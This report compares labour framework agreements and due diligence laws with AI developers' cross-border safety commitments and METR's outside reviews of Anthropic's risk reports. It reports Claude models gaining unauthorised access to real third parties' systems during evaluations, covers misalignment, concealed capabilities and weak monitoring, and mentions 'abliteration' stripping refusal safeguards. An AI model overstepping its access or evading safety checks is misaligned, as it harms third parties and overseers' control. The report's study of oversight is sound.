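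Two agreements on sexual harassment go further than the Accord in that the supplier signed as well as the brands. In Lesotho, an investigation found that managers at factories of the Taiwanese company Nien Hsing had coerced women into sex in return for keeping their jobs. In 2019 Levi Strauss, Kontoor Brands and The Children's Place agreed with local unions and women's groups to reduce their orders if Nien Hsing did not comply with a new independent complaints system. The Dindigul agreement in Tamil Nadu, India, followed the killing of Jeyasre Kathiravel, a young garment worker. Police arrested her supervisor. The supplier, Eastman Exports, signed the agreement with a local women-led union in 2022. H&M made its own binding commitment to support the agreement, and Gap and PVH followed.

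A supplier that has signed can't refuse to take part by saying it never agreed to anything, as Gokaldas could when H&M's monitoring committee asked it to meet. But each of these agreements covers a single company's factories and followed a scandal that brands could not ignore. ACT has had no comparable scandal behind it, which may partly explain why it has grown slowly.

One agreement may also make the next easier to reach. For a 2020 study of how ACT began, Sarah Ashwin and colleagues interviewed staff at 45 garment brands and retailers, along with unions and other groups. They concluded that earlier cooperation with unions, under the Accord and framework agreements, had built the trust and shared understanding that ACT needed. This is plausible, because a brand that has sat on a committee with IndustriALL for years knows what the federation is likely to demand. But companies willing to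 work with unions would tend to sign several agreements anyway, so interviews alone can't show how much the earlier ones contributed.

An existing agreement can also give a company a reason to refuse a stricter one, as Inditex's framework agreement did when the company stayed out of the Cambodian wage deal.

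## National courts and due diligence laws

The two brands in The Hague had accepted arbitration when they signed the Accord. Few companies with a global framework agreement have done the same, so a union that wants a binding ruling usually has to convince an ordinary court that the agreement has legal force. Since 2017, unions in some countries have also been able to use due diligence laws, which require large companies to look for human rights risks and act on them, whether or not they have signed an agreement.

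### How a court might treat an agreement

Some companies and unions have stated in their agreement that it has no legal force. According to Avelar Pereira, the closing clause of ThyssenKrupp's 2015 agreement excludes any legal effect, even between its signatories. Hadwiger thinks legal enforceability makes little practical difference for other agreements too, because by the time a dispute reached a judge, the cooperation on which the agreement rests would have failed, and neither side wants that.

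Other lawyers argue that an agreement without such a clause can be a contract. In the United States, a court could treat it as a labour contract if the parties intended it to bind them. Some Canadian and Spanish scholars also think their courts could hear such cases, while German scholars are divided.

If IndustriALL sued a German company in Germany over the sacking of organisers at a Brazilian subsidiary, the German court would have jurisdiction under EU rules because the company is based there. The court would then have to decide which country's law applies. If the parties had not chosen one in the agreement, the court would look for the country most closely connected with the agreement, which is hard to identify when the agreement covers the whole world. Even if IndustriALL won, it probably couldn't claim damages, because the workers, not the federation, had lost money. At best, the court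 might order headquarters to keep a specific promise, such as investigating the complaint. The agreement would not bind suppliers, because they had not signed it.

Avelar Pereira prefers to treat the stronger agreements as collective agreements. They largely fit an ILO recommendation's definition, which covers written agreements on working conditions between employers and workers' organisations. On this view, an agreement can bind the parties even if no court enforces it. British collective agreements, for example, have no legal effect on an individual's employment unless the employment contract includes them. But a British union can threaten to strike if an employer breaks its word, which a global union federation can rarely do.

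Under consumer law, a court could also hold a company to an agreement as a public promise. In 1998 a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike for false advertising over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2002. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were false. This route is less promising for framework agreements because many companies hardly mention theirs in public.

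Because unions have rarely tested framework agreements in court, Avelar Pereira turns to two cases about Walmart's codes of conduct. In one, workers from China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued the company in Los Angeles. They argued that the code its suppliers had to sign obliged Walmart to monitor the factories and make the suppliers comply. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2009, reasoning that Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised to.

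In Germany, a works council challenged the rules on employees' private relationships in Walmart's code of conduct. The court sided with the employees and treated the code as binding, because employees who broke it could lose their jobs. Judges therefore seem to look for a definite duty and a stated consequence. In court, a union could probably make some use of Rhodia's promise to end contracts over serious violations, but very little use of a promise to "seek to use" suppliers that accept certain principles.

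### The French law and the La Poste case

The French law of 27 March 2017 applies to companies that, counting their subsidiaries, have employed at least 5,000 people in France or 10,000 worldwide for two years in a row. Each must publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out. The plan must cover serious risks to human rights, health, safety and the environment in the company, its subsidiaries, and the suppliers and subcontractors it regularly works with. It must contain a map that ranks the risks, procedures for assessing subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent harm, an alert system for complaints, and a way to monitor the results.

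A union that finds the plan inadequate can send the company a formal notice and then ask a court to order improvements. The first ruling on the merits concerned La Poste, the French postal group, which has about 232,700 employees. The union SUD PTT was worried about undeclared and undocumented migrant workers at La Poste's subcontractors, according to *Protecting Workers' Rights in Global Supply Chains* (Vogt and Subasinghe, 2024). The union sent its notice in May 2021 and sued that December. Two years later, a Paris court granted about half of what the union had asked for.

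| Request | Decision in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| A map that identifies, analyses and ranks risks | Ordered |
| Procedures for assessing subcontractors against those risks | Ordered |
| An alert system, after working on it with the unions | Ordered |
| Published monitoring of the plan's measures | Ordered |
| A list of suppliers and subcontractors | Refused |
| Specific measures against undeclared work and harassment | Refused |
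| Immediate end to contracts with subcontractors that use undeclared workers | Refused |

The court refused the union's request for the list, to protect trade secrets, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *La Poste lawsuit (re undocumented workers in subsidiaries, France)*. It also declined to add a penalty for delay. La Poste appealed against the four orders, but the union did not appeal against the refusals, so the appeal judges considered only the orders. The Cour d'appel de Paris upheld all four in its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025).

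The judges found La Poste's risk map far too general. It described many risks as "controlled" without giving their severity, so readers could not tell which were most serious. It listed child labour and forced labour but left out illegal employment, although the case file showed this to be a significant risk. La Poste's checks on subcontractors were also too general, because it had not based them on a proper ranking of risks.

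The ruling on the alert system matters most to unions. The law requires a company to set up the system "en concertation" with its representative unions. La Poste had invited the unions to yearly meetings and sent them slides, but the slides described reporting channels the company had already opened in 2011 and 2019. The court held that the company must inform the unions and exchange views and proposals with them before it designs the system. La Poste had to prove that it had done so, and it had no minutes of the meetings.

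Companies could learn from this that the minutes of a joint committee are useful evidence. A framework agreement could provide such a committee, but only if the company's representative French unions sit on it. The law gives no similar right to unions at foreign suppliers, though their members may be more likely to need the alert system. It only encourages companies to draw up the rest of the plan with their stakeholders.

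The court granted the union orders about documents and procedures but refused the requests that would have changed subcontractors' conduct most directly. Vogt and Subasinghe cite research by Bonnitcha and McCorquodale that helps explain this. Human rights lawyers understand due diligence as a standard of conduct, while business people understand it as a process for managing risk. The French court mostly enforced a process. A better risk map may lead La Poste to inspect the right subcontractors, but the ruling doesn't show whether it has.

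The case was also slow. The appeal judges ruled four years after the union's notice, on a plan that La Poste had published in March 2022. La Poste (2025) pointed out that it had carried out part of the 2023 judgment before the appeal ruling, and argued that the appeal court had substantially corrected the first court's reading of the law. The unions at Gokaldas, by contrast, won their settlement within eight months, using H&M's framework agreement and a campaign.

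Another French case is closer to the disputes that unions raise under framework agreements. In March 2022, a Turkish union sued the cosmetics company Yves Rocher over violations of trade union rights at its subsidiary Kosan Kozmetik. Yves Rocher argued that the court could not hear the claim, and the case was still at the pre-trial stage when Vogt and Subasinghe wrote.

### Germany's law

A government agency, BAFA, enforces Germany's supply chain law, which was passed in 2021, and can investigate companies and fine them. It opened an investigation into German companies after migrant truck drivers went on strike at Gräfenhausen in 2023. The law gives people harmed by a company no explicit right to sue for compensation, and the general rules of German civil law make such claims difficult.

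In May 2024, the United Auto Workers (UAW) complained to BAFA that Mercedes-Benz had unlawfully pressed workers in Alabama to reject the union, which then lost the vote. Mercedes, formerly called Daimler, already had a framework agreement known for its dispute process, but the UAW apparently saw an advantage in going to a body that could fine the company. BAFA had taken no action when Vogt and Subasinghe wrote. Both work for labour organisations, Subasinghe as legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, but the filing and the delay don't depend on their opinion of the law.

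The German government has since moved to weaken the law. In September 2025, the cabinet approved a bill that would end the duty of companies with at least 1,000 employees to publish an annual report on their compliance. According to *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, a summary from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), companies would still have to look for risks and act on them, and parliament was expected to pass the bill in early 2026. The text published by the Bundestag (2025) backdates the main changes to 1 January 2023, so companies would not owe reports for earlier years either, and unions would lose a public source of evidence.

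The bill keeps a fine for failing to set up a complaints procedure. The maximum is €800,000, but the bill also applies a provision that raises this limit tenfold for companies. It is unclear how often BAFA would impose the fine. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported in the summer of 2026 that the economy ministry was systematically weakening the agency's checks. A minister can therefore make the law less effective without waiting for parliament.

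### The EU directive before and after the amendments

The EU adopted a due diligence directive in June 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. The amendments, in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), are in force. Member states have until 26 July 2028, two years later than the original deadline, to write the rules into national law, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). Companies must comply by July 2029.

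The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The 2024 thresholds for EU companies were 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. A French company with 6,000 employees in France and a turnover of €1 billion would be subject to the 2017 law but not the directive. When France adapts its law, it will have to decide whether to keep its wider coverage.

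The 2024 text also contained a common rule that let victims sue a company for harm caused by its failure to exercise due diligence. The amendments removed that rule, so victims will depend on each country's liability law. The amendments also capped fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. BIICL's *From Transposition to Transformation*, a report on a May 2026 workshop of policymakers and experts, warns that the changes give national choices more weight and may fragment the law. A union may then be able to win compensation for its members in one country but not in another.

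Companies may also prioritize their direct business partners when risks in several areas are equally likely and equally severe. That seems reasonable for a company with limited staff, but a company that has never looked closely at its lower-tier suppliers may wrongly conclude that the risks there are no greater than among its direct partners.

### Whether companies consult unions and sign more agreements

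If the laws strengthened framework agreements, companies would probably consult unions more, and eventually sign more or better agreements. A study by Marie-Noëlle Lopez, summarised in the ITC ILO volume, found that unions' involvement in due diligence was uneven and often limited. It was based on several dozen interviews, mainly with French companies and with worker representatives. Some companies consulted or informed unions, but rarely did so routinely. The departments for due diligence, social responsibility and industrial relations often didn't coordinate, and many companies treated due diligence as a matter of legal compliance.

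Vogt and Subasinghe cite a World Benchmarking Alliance survey of 2,000 of the world's most influential companies. About 80 per cent scored zero on the first steps of due diligence. Of the roughly 400 that did some, only 9 per cent, or about 36 companies, gave examples of how they engaged with the people affected, though others may consult unions without publishing examples. Because most of the 2,000 were not subject to the French or German law, the survey is better evidence of what companies do voluntarily than of what the laws achieve.

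There is little direct evidence on whether due diligence laws lead companies to sign new agreements. PSA and Solvay added due diligence commitments when they renewed their agreements in 2017 and 2022, but the total number of signatories has not surged since 2020. French and German companies signed many of the early agreements long before either country had a due diligence law, so a new French agreement may have more to do with tradition than with the 2017 law.

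Vogt and Subasinghe add that union membership and collective bargaining coverage have not risen in the more than ten years since the United Nations adopted its principles on business and human rights. That is weak evidence against due diligence laws, because national law and changes in industry affect both figures much more. Vogt and Subasinghe placed some hope in the 2024 directive's duty to consult trade unions, but companies will not have to comply with it until 2029.

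### Whether the laws replace the agreements or strengthen them

The argument that the laws make agreements redundant is strongest where both require the same things. A company covered by the French law must analyse risks and run a complaints system, whatever it has agreed with a union. The EU directive will also cover companies that never wanted an agreement. Nestlé, which refused to sign one with the IUF, has annual EU sales far above €1.5 billion, so it should have to comply.

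However, the laws don't give the IUF a standing committee with Nestlé's headquarters or a person to call when a plant manager sacks an organiser. Vogt and Subasinghe point out that even when a company takes due diligence seriously, the company, not the workers, runs the process. The laws also depend on politics, whereas a framework agreement, though fragile too, doesn't end with a change of government. Germany moved to end its reporting duty less than three years after the law took effect, and the EU raised its thresholds before the directive had applied to any company.

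The laws also don't directly punish a company for breaking an agreement. A union has to show that the breach is a failure of due diligence as well. For example, if a French company named its framework agreement as a measure in its vigilance plan and then ignored complaints made under the agreement, a union could argue that the company had not carried out its plan effectively, as the law requires. The argument looks sound, but the La Poste judgment is not encouraging, because the court refused to order measures against specific abuses.

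An agreement can help a union make its case to an authority, though. Suppose a German company saves €500,000 by ignoring a complaint, and the fine would be €8 million. If the authority has a 2 per cent chance of finding out and imposing the fine, the expected cost is €160,000, which is less than the company saves. If the agreement has given the union two years of letters and committee minutes showing that headquarters knew, the chance might rise to 10 per cent. The expected cost is then €800,000, and settling is cheaper. The fine and the evidence are therefore more effective together than separately. This works only if the authority is willing to act, which is now doubtful in Germany.

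Signing an agreement doesn't protect a company from the law. The *EU Framework on Business and Human Rights* calls for a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures, and states that joining a voluntary initiative does not reduce a company's responsibility. That statement was written about industry schemes, but the same reasoning should apply to framework agreements. It prevents companies from using a weak agreement to avoid responsibility, but it also removes one reason to sign.

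Companies may become more cautious about what they promise, because a specific commitment they fail to keep could be used against them in court. A company worried about this can copy ThyssenKrupp's clause or use general wording. PSA and Solvay instead made more specific commitments as the laws approached.

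## What AI developers have promised across borders and what they have done

AI developers began making joint promises on safety in 2023. Like a global framework agreement, a voluntary AI commitment applies one standard to a company's business everywhere, and courts are unlikely to enforce it. But developers usually make these promises to governments or the public, so no outside party has the kind of standing right that IndustriALL has at H&M to bring complaints to headquarters.

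### Washington, Seoul and Hiroshima

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model.

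The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, but set no dates for carrying them out. The White House created no mechanism for checking on them either, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

In July the promises were also limited to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so they would not have applied to a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House changed them to cover any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

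At the Bletchley summit in Britain that November, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute had no legal power to demand that access.

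The next summit, in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, and unlike the White House group they included firms from the Middle East and Asia, such as G42, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure and manage severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds, chosen by the company, beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

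The Seoul commitments had a deadline, the summit in Paris in February 2025, and required a document that outsiders could look for. Three days before that summit opened, the British government was still adding companies to the list of signatories on its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The summit would have been a natural occasion to ask who had published a framework and who had not. But presentations on the frameworks took place in hotels around the city, away from the main event, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

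The G7 countries adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through the Hiroshima process. It lists 11 actions, including risk management and public reporting, but companies did not sign it the way they signed the White House commitments. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer questions about how they apply the code. Twenty organisations, many of them Japanese, reported in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them, so readers can do little more than compare what companies say about themselves.

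### The Paris Call and the European code

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. It leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and it isn't clear why.

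Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

As in framework agreements, how firm a promise is depends largely on its verb. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. The shutdown promise is fairly firm, and an outside expert could test it. But developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply by carrying on as before. On warnings about serious incidents, they only recognise the value of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

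The strongest language concerns "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised. This promise may mean very little for a company whose home government has set no such standards and has not signed.

The Canadian version of the text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version also list verification. Verification seems to have been added late, and the signatories did not agree on who would do it.

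The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with a law, the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and has to show that it complies in another way.

Companies that signed the safety chapter must give the European Commission's AI Office a risk framework and a report on each of their most capable models by the time it goes on sale. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the fine is for breaking the Act, so a company that broke only a promise in the code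 would not automatically be fined.

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. The EU's rules on hazardous substances also applied through market access, and so reached electronics suppliers that the industry's own labour code had not.

| Commitment | Companies | Deadline | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 | None | Nobody appointed | No set consequence |
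| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at first | Framework by February 2025 | Nobody appointed | No set consequence |
| Hiroshima code and OECD reports | 20 reports in the first round | Regular updates | The OECD publishes, without an audit | No set consequence |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Ten at first | None | Evaluators, "where appropriate" | No set consequence |
| EU code, 2025 | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | By a model's release, and within days for incidents | The EU's AI Office | Possible fine under the AI Act |

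### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every answer and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

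The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, with evidence for 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent and Google at 77 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute.

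The worst result was on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent. The lower figure must be right, because the three best companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, scored two thirds each, and the other two with any points can't have scored more than one third each, which makes the average at most 17 per cent.

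A zero, however, means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might also have good reason to say little about security, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all described some of their controls. Meta's zero may mean less than the others because the promise covered proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta gave away the weights of its main model at the time.

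Other scores are too generous. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them got full marks because they had no models that made either. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to reward constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

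We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Studies of framework agreements have the same selection problem. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 per cent against 41 for the other companies, but they are also the biggest developers, with the most staff to write such documents. With scores from before July 2023, we could see which practices the companies adopted after signing.

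### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The response to the Seoul deadline is better evidence that a promise can affect conduct. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a framework in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or at the start of the Paris summit. They might have published one eventually anyway, but the deadline probably explains why all four did so within ten days.

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, so by METR's count six signatories had missed the date, including IBM, Mistral and Zhipu. xAI had published only a draft, and it then missed its own May deadline for the final version, which came out in August. The late companies seem to have lost only some goodwill among people who follow the subject closely.

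Keeping a framework up to date is harder to check than publishing one. Google's September 2025 update extended its framework to more risks, including models that manipulate people. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 by reserving the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, since one company's restraint does less good when its rivals show none. But every signatory can make the same argument, and if they all do, the least careful company sets the standard.

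The third version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this in a list of criticisms that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed steps the company had taken for safety at some sacrifice, such as its strong safeguards against biological misuse and its support for SB 53, California's AI transparency law.

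Abandoning a unilateral stop seems hard to reconcile with the companies' promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Anthropic could correctly reply that it chooses its own thresholds. By August 2026 it had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). Some such changes are improvements, because developers learn more about the risks, but outsiders still need to compare the versions line by line to find out whether a company met its standard or changed it.

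Safety reports on individual models have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. It considered the release experimental, but the model was already available to the public. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both companies interpreted for themselves when the promise applied, much as Volkswagen and Siemens did under their framework agreements.

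### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the most developed outside check on a developer's own safety claims. In the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic released METR's review alongside the report.

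When METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it five passages withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR could also check Anthropic's claims against its own measurements of the model.

That access helped when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the argument rested on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model wasn't capable enough. A reviewer who could read only the report would have had to leave the question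 open or trust the company.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a new report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that explains it.

Anthropic first claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could conceal from tests. It then claimed that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to exist without its knowledge. Finally, it claimed that its safeguards, such as monitoring, were likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knew of or that appeared only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from severe misalignment that was pervasive and unknown.

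METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could therefore judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its conclusion, but had to trust that the description was accurate.

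Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or alignment training. This matters for the next model because good safeguards might still work if it is more capable, but limited capabilities would no longer be a reason to think the risk is low.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

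Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, none of which affected its conclusions. The right is still a weakness. If reviewers wrote ten reviews, four of them alarming, and companies blocked two of those four, the public would see eight reviews, a quarter of them alarming, and couldn't tell that the real share was 40 per cent. Anthropic evidently didn't block a harsh review this time, but readers can't tell what another company would do, or what Anthropic would do with a worse review.

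Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much better access that included a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could also now disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact.

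Anthropic did use it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up their own work. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. So METR saw far more than in October, but the public had to rely more heavily on METR's judgement. That may be the best available arrangement when the evidence is commercially valuable, but it works only if readers have good reason to trust the reviewer. One nonprofit also can't review every developer.

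For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a month-long pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google and Meta took part, although neither later signed the Paris Call, so a list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies accept outside scrutiny.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, may also request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders' access has therefore depended on the company's decisions, and it varied widely between March and November.

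### What "across borders" means for an AI developer

A framework agreement reaches other countries through a company's plants and purchase orders. An AI developer does business abroad in several ways and has much more control over some than others.

Foreign subsidiaries are the simplest case, because a developer trains its models centrally and can decide at headquarters who has access to the weights. A manager in its Tokyo or London office has little power to break a safety promise and usually no reason to. This makes the promise much easier to keep abroad than a tyre company's labour commitments, since each plant manager can decide how to treat union organisers.

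Cloud hosts are separate companies that sell access to a developer's model from their own data centres. The developer needs a contract to make them follow its rules, as a clothing brand does with its suppliers. But the largest hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are bigger than most developers, and a developer that is unhappy with one of them has few alternatives. All three signed the White House and Seoul commitments themselves.

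Thousands of firms build products on someone else's model. As long as they reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer at once. Its power over them is closer to Lafarge's over the concrete hauliers than to that of a fashion brand over a factory when it buys a twentieth of the output. Like Lafarge, the developer may not want to use that power, in its case because the customers pay it. The White House commitments took little account of differences between companies. Wang and colleagues point out that all signatories, including companies that mostly don't develop models, made the same promises about guarding model weights.

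A developer loses control of a model once people can download its weights. Users in any country can then run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. In the Paris Call, developers only "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models. Their promise to shut models down covers only operations within their control. Several signatories, including Mistral and Hugging Face, have businesses built largely on open models, so they could hardly have promised more. Only promises about what developers do before release, such as testing, can still bind them after the weights are public.

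Developers also rely on contractors to write, label and check training data or run tests, and the usual supplier problems arise with these firms too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without those filters. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report, which counts in favor of its reporting, but the filters had been off for eleven months.

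In four cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic ran with the outside partner that had built them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third parties' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

The company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and announced them in July. That search had missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August while assembling material to share with METR (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

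METR had not yet examined the transcripts, so the prospect of an outside check had some effect by itself. The number of incidents would probably have stayed at three if Anthropic had not needed to prepare the material for someone else. Similarly, local managers at Electronics hurried to publish the framework agreement before the committee visited.

### Content moderators and Teleperformance

The AI commitments barely cover contractors' workers. Signatories of the White House commitments and the Paris Call promised nothing about the pay or working conditions of the people who label data or review disturbing material for them. The Paris Call mentions confidential channels for whistleblowers, but that promise came from governments and concerns systemic risks.

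The 2022 agreement between UNI and Teleperformance is therefore one of the few cross-border promises that cover this kind of work. The scandal before the signing was caused by the conditions of Colombian moderators who reviewed videos for TikTok.

The documented changes on site are the access that unions gained in Colombia and the recognition they won in Ireland. These are real gains, but they come before bargaining and do not by themselves raise moderators' pay or reduce the hours they spend watching child abuse. Teleperformance can't decide all of this alone, because the client chooses which material needs human review and how quickly, and agrees a price that has to cover any extra breaks or counselling. TikTok did not sign the agreement, so UNI has no more claim on it than the Cambodian unions at River Rich had on Inditex's purchasing department.

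An AI developer that hires such a contractor is in TikTok's position. It benefits from a workforce with some protection, but if a union wins better terms, the developer can move the work to a cheaper firm without breaking any promise.

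## Which features would make AI developers' commitments bind

In the labour cases, companies mostly kept their promises abroad when somebody else could check on them and had a reason to. Six features recur in the cases where companies changed their conduct. Nobody has isolated the effect of any single feature, because the agreements with the strictest checks also tended to have the most determined unions behind them.

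| Feature | Labour evidence | Nearest AI equivalent | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterparty with its own interest in compliance | Fairly strong: unions pressed for almost every clear improvement | Governments, safety groups, staff | Governments only, with mixed interests |
| People inside who can report | Strong: most corrected breaches came to light this way | Employees, embedded evaluators | Partly |
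| Scheduled checks | Strong for building safety, thinner for union rights | Outside tests before each release | Partly |
| A joint body with a fixed agenda | Moderate: a few companies | A committee of developers and outsiders | No, only meetings among companies |
| An outsider whose decision binds | Moderate: two settlements, no award | An arbitrator | No |
| Buyers who will drop a violator | Fairly strong, when they buy enough | Cloud hosts, large customers | No |

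### What AI developers have so far

The newest joint promise is an agreement with the US government. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A union has reason to complain when a company breaks its word, because its members lose their jobs or pay. The government has a weaker reason to press a complaint that would slow an American company down, because it wants these companies to stay ahead as well as wanting safe AI.

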